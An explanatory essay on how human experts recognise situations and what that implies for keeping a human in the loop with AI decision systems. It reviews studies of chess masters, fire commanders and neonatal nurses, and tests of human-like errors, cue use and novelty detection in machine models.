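# Human-like pattern recognition in AI decision systems and the case for keeping a human in the loop

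## How experts recognise a situation, and what a human in the loop is

Pattern recognition means matching a present case to patterns stored from earlier cases. People do it when, for example, an experienced ward nurse looks at a newborn baby and thinks the child is falling ill, and machines do it when a program trained on thousands of old X-rays marks a spot on a new one. Hospitals and armed forces now use such programs alongside experienced staff, and they often require a person to decide or approve before the program's output takes effect. This requirement is usually called having a human in the loop.

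Requiring a human in the loop makes sense if that person can improve the decision. An experienced nurse or officer might recognise things that the program misses, or notice when it has gone wrong. How far to rely on this ability depends on what expert recognition is and where it works. Psychologists had studied those questions for decades before clinics began using learning programs.

### Patterns in chess

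Much of the theory began with chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what separates masters from weaker players. He found that masters consider about as many possibilities as other players, perhaps fewer, and look no further ahead, but the possibilities they consider tend to be good. Masters stood out for their memory of positions. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could put nearly all the pieces back in place. This ability fell off sharply below master level.

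Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. After seeing a position for five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random over the board, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and playing strength made no difference.

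So the master's memory is not better in general. Chase and Simon attribute his recall of chess positions to seeing familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks. A person can keep only about five items in mind at once, but five groups of four or five pieces cover 20 pieces or more. To find the groups, they timed players putting the pieces back and treated any pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between one group and the next. The groups seem to matter more than memory of whole games. In a further test, the master recognised four of the nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the rest, with 83 per cent of the pieces correct compared with 79 per cent.

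The study had only three players, and later work has qualified its result for random boards. A 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, found that experts keep a slight but robust advantage even on those boards. If anything, this supports the theory, because a few small familiar groups of pieces will appear by chance on any board.

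Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to build up, as Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Nobody has counted these patterns. The figure of 50,000 goes back to a computer simulation of recall, and Dennis Holding, a psychologist of chess, thought it too large. The theory doesn't depend on the exact number, only on the store of patterns being large and quick to search. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, a paper in the same line of research, compares expert memory to an indexed database in which cues in the situation lead straight to the relevant entry.

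A cue is a feature of a situation that indicates what kind of situation it is. Simon used cues to define intuition. A cue gives the expert access to something in memory, and that supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. On this view, the nurse who sees that a baby is ill does the same sort of thing as a small child who sees that an animal is a dog, and neither may be able to say how they do it.

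### A rescue from an overpass

Unlike chess players, fire commanders have little time to think and can't see everything that matters. In the standard decision theories of the 1980s, a person lists the options, scores each on several dimensions and picks the one with the highest total. It was hard to see how anyone could do that while a building burned. To find out what fire commanders do instead, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers for the US Army about 32 difficult incidents. The officers had 23 years' experience on average. They usually thought of only one option, whereas the researchers had guessed that a commander in a hurry would compare two.

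One of the incidents was the rescue of a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on one of the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed onto the supports and were holding her arms and legs when their commander arrived. He first had to recognise what kind of situation he was in. Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model describes how experts go on from there. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) explain that recognising a situation gives the expert four things together. Some cues stand out, in this case that the woman lay face down. A goal seems within reach, which here was to give her firm support. A typical action comes to mind. The expert also forms expectations about what should happen next, and later uses them to check whether he has understood the situation.

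The typical action was to use the Kingsley harness, a piece of rescue equipment that snaps on quickly. The commander did not compare it with the alternatives. He pictured his crew using it, a step known in the model as mental simulation. The harness straps on from the front, so they would have to turn her over, and he could see that this would endanger both her and them. Fastening it from behind would severely strain her back, as tests confirmed the next day. He rejected the harness and thought of a Howd strap, which loops round a victim but also attaches from the front. He looked for other ways to use the strap but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to their ladders. It goes on easily from behind, it has one buckle, and a rope could tie it to the men above. He ordered the belt less than a minute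 after he arrived.

He had considered four options one at a time and stopped at the first that seemed workable. Simon called this satisficing, which means settling on an option that is good enough without looking for the best. In an emergency, it ensures that the commander always has some action ready. While the crew were fumbling with a Howd strap to raise the woman, she began to roll off the support, and a second crew on a ladder below called that they could catch her. The commander had her guided down in the ladder belt. Ladder belts fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she was slender, so she slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of the crew below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. Fire crews no longer think of rope as a main rescue tool, so he had not thought of it. Picturing an action may show a commander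 that it will fail, but it cannot help him assess an action he hasn't thought of.

Another incident, a house fire, shows the use of expectations more clearly. An officer led his crew inside, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back of the house and turned the hose on it. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the room was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought the mismatch itself was the cue, because the heat, the quiet and the water's effect did not fit together as they had in the fires he knew.

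A failed expectation can also change the goal. Klein and colleagues (1993) retold the case of a commander at a four-storey apartment building who saw no smoke from outside and found a laundry chute alight. He thought the fire had only just started and sent crews up with hoses, expecting them to get above it. They reported that it had already passed them. Then he saw smoke coming from under the eaves, imagined how the fire must have run up the chute and along the top corridor, and gave up trying to put it out. He called for more crews and began to search for residents. The front stairway, which he had paid no attention to until then, became an important way out.

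The 1988 study identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At more than 80 per cent of them, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it. Commanders showed signs of weighing two options against each other at fewer than 12 per cent.

There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The officers were describing incidents from memory, a few of them more than five years old. They rarely felt they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternative that made a moment count as a decision point. No one formally checked whether two coders would classify the same answer the same way. However, the interviewers pressed first for signs of deliberate comparison and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none, which should have made the result they got less likely.

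Later studies used a coding method on which coders agreed 87 to 94 per cent of the time, and they found lower shares than the original 80 per cent, which had included trivial decisions. On difficult decisions, experienced fire commanders relied on recognition 58 per cent of the time and novices 46 per cent. Trainee tank platoon leaders, in their first ten days, did so 42 per cent of the time, and experienced design engineers, who were under no time pressure, 60 per cent. It seems safe to conclude that experienced people rely on recognition for more than half of their hard decisions, and more than beginners do. This does not show that they decide well. The 1988 study examined how commanders decide and did not score their decisions as right or wrong, although the researchers noticed some errors of judgment.

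### What the nurses could not say

If experts work by recognition, they may have tacit knowledge, which they cannot easily put into words. The best-known example in this line of research comes from neonatal intensive care. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied 22 nurses, with 13 years' experience on average, who could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first could not explain.

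The researchers then stopped asking for general explanations and took the nurses back through particular cases. Such methods, called cognitive task analysis, assume that people are poor at explaining their own judgments but can recall what they saw and did, and that an interviewer can work out the cues from what they recall. According to Kahneman and Klein, this revealed a range of cues and patterns, some of them not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who reasoned from general medical knowledge could have misread them. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff.

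Experts recognise combinations of cues as well as single ones. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) looks at a disease in which infection destroys part of a newborn's bowel and which kills between 20 and 40 per cent of the babies who get it. Early detection is critical, but the early signs are subtle and easily mistaken for those of an underdeveloped digestive system. Some of them suggest trouble only when they occur together, and a checklist that listed each sign separately would miss these combinations.

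Interviews with nurses can reveal what they attend to, but not how often their alarms are false, and without that rate nobody can say how much better they are than the blood test. Naming a cue also does not enable someone else to perceive it. In a fire at a plastics factory, a commander studied by Klein and colleagues went up to a roof that his men had reported as spongy, felt it under his feet and ordered everyone off. All roofs can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter, so only someone who has walked on many sound and unsound roofs can apply the rule "leave a spongy roof".

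### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman's career began with a less impressive example of expert intuition than those of fire commanders and neonatal nurses. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each of them and how well they would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of insight did not weaken when he learned this. Many studies have also found that simple statistical formulas predict better than experienced clinicians.

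Kahneman and Klein examined why expert intuition works in some cases and fails in others, and they settled on two conditions for it to work. The first is that the environment must have enough validity, meaning that the available cues indicate fairly reliably what is the case or what will happen. A building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs, and so does a baby who is about to become visibly ill. A share's future price gives no signs that the public can use, because the current price would already reflect them, so traders cannot learn to recognise such signs through experience. An environment can be valid even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, a skilled player still finds the good bets more often, and Kahneman and Klein place warfare in the same class.

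The second condition is that the person has had a proper chance to learn the cues, through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Experience in the job is not enough if the particular situation is new. One incident in the 1988 fire study was a blaze at an oil pumping station that took nearly a week to bring under control. The officers were veterans, but they had never dealt with anything like it. They made many of their decisions in long group discussions and eventually called in outside consultants.

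People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, but to him the record looked like skill.

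He was presumably confident, too, which is why confidence is a poor guide. Correct and mistaken intuitions both come to mind as a single answer, and nothing in the experience distinguishes them. Confidence also depends more on how well the pieces of information fit together than on how good they are, so thin, repetitive evidence can leave a person very sure. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the validity of the environment and the person's history of learning it, rather than by the person's confidence.

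The officer in the house with the burning basement knew that something was wrong because the fire was not behaving as fires usually do. This does not show that he could tell how reliable his own judgment was. Kahneman and Klein think that real experts are often good at spotting such anomalies, but that people, experts included, are not good at telling by introspection whether their own judgment comes from skill or a guess. A supervisor who is good at spotting anomalies may well notice when a machine faces a strange case, but may still not know whose judgment to doubt when the machine disagrees about an ordinary one.

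Few professionals meet the two conditions in all of their work. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations and listed those in which experience brings real expertise (livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters among them) and those in which it does not, such as stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some parts of a job and not at others, and they believe it is the rule. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much weaker at detecting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Success at one part of a job makes professionals more confident in the others, and both they and the people who watch them work find it hard to tell where the skill stops. Deciding whether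 a professional's judgment should stand against a program's therefore requires asking how skilled that person is at the particular task.

### Decision support and the loop

A decision support system is software that helps a person make a decision by providing information or a recommendation. The US Army had something like this in mind when it paid for the fire study. In the foreword to Klein and colleagues' report, Edgar Johnson, the technical director of the Army's research institute, wrote that knowledge drawn from experts, once properly codified, would provide the basis for future decision aids.

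Software can take over more or less of a decision. Suppose a program reads a newborn's heart rate and temperature and estimates the chance of an infection. It might only show the estimate, or it might recommend antibiotics. In both cases, a human is in the loop as long as the baby gets antibiotics only if a doctor decides to give them.

The hospital might instead let the program order a blood test by itself, while a nurse acts as a human on the loop, watching its orders and able to cancel any of them. If she does nothing, the test goes ahead. Strictly speaking, the program is no longer decision support, because it makes the decision and she can only stop it from taking effect. Under full automation, nobody is there to stop individual decisions, although people may still review the program's record from time to time. Automatic airport trains are a familiar example. Lending has moved far in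 the same direction, and Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms have largely replaced loan officers in deciding who gets a personal loan.

The labels can mislead, so it is useful to ask what happens when the person does nothing. A weapon that fires unless its operator objects within ten seconds has a human on the loop, but if ten seconds is too short to judge the case, the system is very close to fully automated. A doctor who must approve each recommendation is formally in the loop, but contributes about as little as that operator if they approve several hundred a day without reading them.

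Approving individual cases is different from supervising the system as a whole. Kahneman and Klein agree that an algorithm that replaces human judgment must remain under human supervision, by which they mean that someone tracks how well it performs and whether conditions have changed since it was built. A hospital could do this carefully while letting every recommendation through. Having a doctor sign each recommendation would not provide this supervision if nobody worked out how often the program was wrong.

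A person with the power to decide may still decide badly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with some of the Navy's most advanced technology, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Kahneman and Klein call this a catastrophic failure of expert decision making, and it led the Navy to begin a research programme on decisions under stress. Another difficulty is fractionated expertise, in which a professional is skilled at some tasks in a field but not others. A system that covers a whole ward will put every kind of case before the same doctor, including kinds the doctor has never had the practice or feedback to learn to recognise. In those cases the doctor has the authority to approve a decision but no particular skill at judging it, and neither the doctor nor the doctor's colleagues can easily tell which cases those are.

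## What would make a machine's pattern recognition human-like

A machine's pattern recognition can resemble a person's in four ways. It can give the same answers, make the same errors, or use the same process, which means picking up the same cues and handling them the same way. It can also notice when a case fits no known pattern, as the fire officer did before the floor collapsed.

A program can have some of these and lack the others. For example, a program on a neonatal ward might flag nearly the same babies as an experienced nurse by counting how often staff take each baby's temperature, which they do more often when they are already worried. Its answers and errors would match the nurse's because it would in effect be copying her. But its process would be nothing like hers, and it would be useless on a ward with no experienced nurses to copy. If a baby came in with a disease new to both,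 the nurse might notice that something did not make sense, while the program would produce its usual estimate of the chance of infection.

Matching answers are the easiest similarity to test for, but the weakest evidence that a machine recognizes patterns as people do. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list that always produce the same result by different steps. RPDAgent, a program built on Klein's recognition-primed decision model, matched the decisions of military officers, but that doesn't establish that it reached them in the same way.

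Human-like pattern recognition is not always an advantage. A doctor who checks a program's output can correct it only when the program is wrong and the doctor is right. If the program made exactly the same mistakes as the doctor, the doctor would catch none of them.

### Making the same mistakes

Two doctors who are each right about 80 per cent of their patients may be wrong about the same patients or about different ones, and their accuracy does not reveal which. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with error consistency, which is how far two judges err on the same cases beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They count two judges as agreeing on a case if both are right or both are wrong, and then work out a statistic called kappa:

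kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if their errors were independent. If two doctors are each right on 80 per cent of cases, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In 100 cases, each doctor would then make 20 errors, 12 of them on the same patients, compared with four expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when the errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 when both doctors err on exactly the same cases.

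Kappa cannot be high when one judge is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a program is right on 95 per cent of cases and a doctor on 80 per cent. Even if the doctor misses every case that the program misses, kappa only reaches about 0.35, because the doctor also misses many cases that the program gets right. A low value may therefore partly reflect the program's greater accuracy.

In the 2020 study, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. The researchers compared them with 16 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which recognise images through layers of learned filters and were then the standard technology. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was 0.07. AlexNet, from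 2012, scored 0.08, so years of rising accuracy had not brought the networks closer to people. The networks resembled one another far more than they resembled people. On line drawings, two networks of different design reached 0.79, which suggests that using one to check another would catch fewer errors than a user might hope.

Machines have since come closer. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on filled-in silhouettes, which show only an object's outline. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those were also as consistent with people as people were with each other. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, led the four. The other 30 typically reached about 78 per cent of the human level of consistency. Accuracy was a poor guide to which models erred as people do. SigLIP, an image model trained on captioned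 pictures, was more accurate than the human observers but shared few of their errors, while CLIP, which has similar training, was about as accurate as people and nearly matched the human level of consistency.

The test used 80 images and ten observers, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) added margins of error to a well-known set of earlier scores and found that people still agreed more with each other than with models, but the differences between individual models did not hold up.

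### Shape and texture

Kappa measures how far errors overlap but does not identify the cues behind them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) describes a test that separates two cues, shape and texture, using a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People go by the shape and see a cat, but ResNet-50 ranked "Indian elephant" first, with a probability of 64 per cent. When the researchers retrained the same network on pictures with altered textures, it relied on shape instead, so its preference for texture came from the training pictures, not the network's design.

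The usual score, shape bias, is the share of decisions that follow shape rather than texture, excluding those that follow neither. People score about 0.96. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

Later researchers have questioned what the test measures. The mixed pictures are hard for people too. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people scored 0.73 at recognising the shapes in them and 0.29 at recognising the textures, compared with 0.98 and 0.80 on a clearer set of pictures. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing the texture from the background raised a network's score as much as retraining it did. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dropped the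 forced choice and weakened one cue at a time. They found that the networks relied mostly on shape, but on local pieces of it rather than the whole outline. Models for medical images relied mostly on colour. It therefore seems safer to say that older networks used different cues from people than to say that they could recognise only texture. This matters in medicine because medical images contain shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not in other hospitals.

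Training on more human-like experience can change which cues a network uses. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training schedule modelled on how human sight develops, which brought ResNet-50 close to human levels of shape bias. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), Wolff, Klein and colleagues report a way to get a similar result with much less computation. They were trying to explain why Imagen, an image-generating program, had set the record for human-like errors. They noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. This might explain the record, which some researchers had attributed to Imagen's having learned to generate pictures and not just label them. So Wolff and colleagues blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP, an ordinary labelling model,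 without retraining it.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring gave OpenCLIP exactly the human shape bias and the human accuracy, but its errors still overlapped less with people's than people's errors do with one another's. Imagen had an almost perfect shape bias, and its errors overlapped even less with people's. Relying on shape as much as people do is therefore not enough to make a model get the same pictures wrong.

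Wolff and colleagues base their explanation on human eyesight. In a glance of a fifth of a second, human vision loses fine detail, and the best amount of blur was close to what the eye and the early visual system filter out. Blurring makes the model's input more human-like, regardless of how the model then processes it.

It also lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Wolff and colleagues think some such loss is unavoidable, because a machine that is more accurate than people must be using features that people do not. That does not quite follow, since a machine might use the same features with fewer lapses. But the way kappa is calculated leads to a similar conclusion, because a model near perfect accuracy has hardly any errors left to share with people.

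### Grouping things as people do

Researchers also compare which objects people and models treat as alike. They usually show three objects and ask the person or model to pick the odd one out. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects, made by people and by two language models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For each group, they identified 66 dimensions that accounted for the choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether an object is related to animals, and the models' dimensions were close to the human ones.

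People group things at several levels, from "pet dog" up to "animal". The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* reports that machine learning systems often fail to capture these levels. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Müller and Lampinen (2024) tried to correct this in vision models by training a "teacher" model to imitate people's similarity judgments and then using it to train other models. The work appeared in Nature in November 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025), where part of the team worked, reported that the method made models more robust and better at generalising.

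If independent tests confirm this, there is a practical reason to want models to be somewhat human-like. Copying the way people group things seems to help a model with pictures unlike those it learned from, though copying people's errors makes it less accurate. However, a model that groups one kind of thing as people do may not do so with another. Athreya and Malladi also tested models on the colours of marks in charts and on everyday objects, and the ranking of the models changed a good deal from task to task. In one group of models, the one that best matched people's judgments of colour was only average at picking the odd object out.

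### Centaur

Recognising pictures is a narrow test of human-like pattern recognition. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) presents Centaur, a program meant to predict what people will choose in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. The researchers started from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, kept the original model unchanged, and attached small trainable parts that added 0.15 per cent to its size. They trained these parts on Psych-101, which covers 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines to win points. In another, they learn to predict the weather from tarot cards. The researchers wrote out each session as text and trained Centaur to predict only the participant's choices, using the instructions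 and everything the participant had done up to that point.

The team kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made. (This is a geometric average, equal to a negative log-likelihood of 0.44; a lower negative log-likelihood is better.) Specialised models, which psychologists had built for particular experiments, assigned about 57 per cent, and Llama without the extra training assigned about 56 per cent. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

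It also kept its lead on some experiments that were not in its training data. It predicted choices in a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and in a game with three slot machines, a number the training data did not include. It did better than Llama on logic problems, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data, but there was no specialised model to compare it with.

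Binz and colleagues then let Centaur play some experiments by itself, with its own choices fed back to it. In one slot-machine game, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another test, using simple economic games, it correctly predicted people's behaviour 64 per cent of the time and an artificial player's 35 per cent of the time. Human participants had also predicted people more accurately than the artificial player.

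Critics tested Centaur outside the situations where it had done well. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reports that critics objected that it could recall far too many digits and that its reaction times were superhuman. Yet Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, includes experiments on how many digits people can remember. The mismatch probably arises because Centaur can use a participant's earlier answers, which reveal that person's limits, to predict the next one. When it does the task itself, it has no such answers to use, and its memory isn't limited the way a person's is.

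In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the instructions given to Centaur. People choose differently when told to do something different, so this change should expose a model that has only learned which answers usually follow which text. They concluded that Centaur is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions.

A further objection would apply even if Centaur passed every behavioural test. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices, and that the same method could be fitted to data that have nothing to do with minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone would rate a thinking system and an unthinking one as equal. Binz and colleagues could reply that Centaur predicts artificial players poorly, so it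 has learned something specific to people. However, this concerns how people behave, while the objection is about the process that produces their behaviour. The evidence supports using Centaur to predict choices in experiments like those it learned from, but gives little reason to think that it makes those choices as people do.

### Solving a puzzle by the intended rule

Researchers can examine how a solver reaches an answer more directly by asking for the rule behind it. They have done this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that Chollet considered nearly innate in people, such as objects, number and simple geometry. Every puzzle has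 its own rule, so remembering earlier puzzles helps less than remembering positions does in chess.

Machines can clearly score highly on new patterns, and their scores have risen quickly. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 76 or 88 per cent of one set of the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, depending on how much computing it used. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model had reached 97.5 per cent by July 2026. A much harder version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. People can solve all of it, but the best model at the time scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

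These scores measure right answers, which a model can reach using the wrong rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for this in ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside". When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the puzzles, people did far better than any machine. Two years later, o3 solved 76 per cent when it received the grids as numbers and could run its own code, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73 per cent. The researchers also had each model write down its rule, and compared it with the one the puzzle designers had intended.

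In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour code number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but the code numbers were arbitrary labels, and the rule gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 counted how often each colour appeared and used the code numbers to choose among the rarest, which happened to give the right answer.

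For both o3 and Gemini, about 27 per cent of correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people. The written rules seem to be a fair guide to how the models got their answers, since the answer followed from the rule in over 90 per cent of the cases checked.

When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, the mismatch went the other way. o3 solved only 29 per cent but gave the intended rule for 40 per cent, so it often found the right rule but failed to apply it. Scoring only the answers would have overrated the models on text and underrated them on pictures.

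The comparison with people is not entirely fair. People might also have used odd numerical rules if they had received the grids as numbers, but nobody has tested this. About a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers were too unclear to classify. The three models are also old, and newer ones may follow the intended rules more often.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply the same rule again and again. It used 1,600 new puzzles, which no model could have seen in training, and gave each one ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best of the freely downloadable models tested got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. Some of these failures may be slips, because one wrong cell spoils a grid. Internally, the models represented puzzles similarly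 when they involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even if the puzzles belonged to different concepts. The models' abstractions were stable but were not mainly the ones the puzzle designers had in mind. The study left out the large commercial models, so its results don't show whether those do better.

### Noticing that nothing fits

Solving a new puzzle is different from noticing that a case is new. People attempting an ARC puzzle expect an unfamiliar rule, but the officer in the burning house had no warning that his case was unusual. Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs are rough engineering counterparts to his sense that something was odd.

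A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the babies it gives an 80 per cent chance of infection, about 80 per cent should turn out to be infected. A hospital can check this against its records. A program could be better calibrated than many experts, whose confidence Kahneman and Klein found to be a poor guide to whether they are right. But calibration is an average over many cases. Suppose a program is 90 per cent confident about each of 1,000 babies and is right about 900 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, yet its 100 errors could include every baby with a rare disease missing from its training data.

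For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave a probability of 64 per cent to "Indian elephant", 26 per cent to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 10 per cent to "black swan". A standard classifier has to divide 100 per cent among the categories it has learned, and it has no category for an animal that does not exist.

Treating low confidence as a warning is a simple but unreliable remedy. An alarm that goes off below 70 per cent would have caught the network's mistake with the cat. But it would have stayed silent when Geirhos and Michaelis gave the network a picture of only elephant skin, which it classified as "Indian elephant" with 81 per cent confidence. The alarm would also go off for ordinary pictures that are blurred or hard to tell apart.

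A better method is to measure how far a new case lies from the training cases in the model's internal representation. The result depends on which features the model represents. If it relies on texture, an image of a cat with elephant skin will lie close to the training images of elephants and seem familiar.

The closest counterpart to the officer would be a program that predicts what should happen next and raises an alarm if it doesn't. The officer expected the water to cool the fire. A program on a ward could predict a baby's temperature and heart rate over the next few hours and alert a nurse when the readings departed from the prediction. Like the officer, it would not need to identify the problem first.

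Truly unfamiliar cases are rare, so most such alarms may be false. Suppose one case in 100 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary cases. In 10,000 cases it will flag 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in six is justified. A nurse who learns that most alarms are false may stop paying attention to them.

The nurse also can't rely on her own sense of what is odd to judge when the program is facing a case it can't handle. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and models on new kinds of distorted pictures and found that error consistency between them ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so what was hard for one was often not hard for the other. A picture that looks normal to a person may be unlike anything in the training data, and the program may easily handle one that looks strange. Even when the program correctly reports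 that a case is unfamiliar and hands it over, the person may never have seen one like it either, as with the veteran officers at the oil pumping station.

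## Programs built to recognise situations as experts do

In the 1980s, companies and armed forces built many programs called expert systems, which stored specialist knowledge as rules such as "if the roof feels spongy, leave it". The builders asked experts which cues mattered, and soon found that getting this knowledge was harder than programming it. Experts often struggle to explain how they recognise a situation, as did the neonatal nurses who at first could not say how they knew that a baby was ill.

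Interviewers learn more when they ask about particular situations, but gaps remain. Stanard, Hutton and colleagues, in *A Computational Model of Driver Decision Making at an Intersection*, describe a simulated driver that approaches a traffic light. To find out which cues it should attend to, they interviewed six people for an hour each, four of whom they counted as experts because they had driven for at least two years. The drivers easily named the colour of the light and the presence of a police car, but found other cues hard to express in a few words. Some mentioned a point of no return, beyond which a car cannot stop safely before the junction. That point depends on the car's speed, the road, the brakes and the driver's reaction time, and few drivers could say how they judge it.

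The researchers also needed to know which action goes with each combination of cues. The interviews did not cover every combination, so the researchers filled in many of the actions from their own understanding of driving. This does little harm with traffic lights, since the researchers presumably drive too. A programmer who has never worked on a neonatal ward cannot fill the gaps in a nurse's account this way.

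### The Dreyfus brothers' argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, thought better interviews would not solve the problem. In a 1980 report for the US Air Force, and in later books, they described five stages from novice to expert. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as the reading on a speedometer. A competent performer chooses a plan and works through it deliberately. An expert sees what to do and normally acts without applying a rule. For example, an expert driver who enters a wet bend too fast feels it and eases off the accelerator without recalling a safe speed for bends.

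If the brothers are right, there are no rules behind an expert's skill for an interviewer to find. An expert who is asked for rules could only give the kind that beginners use, and a program made from them would be competent at best.

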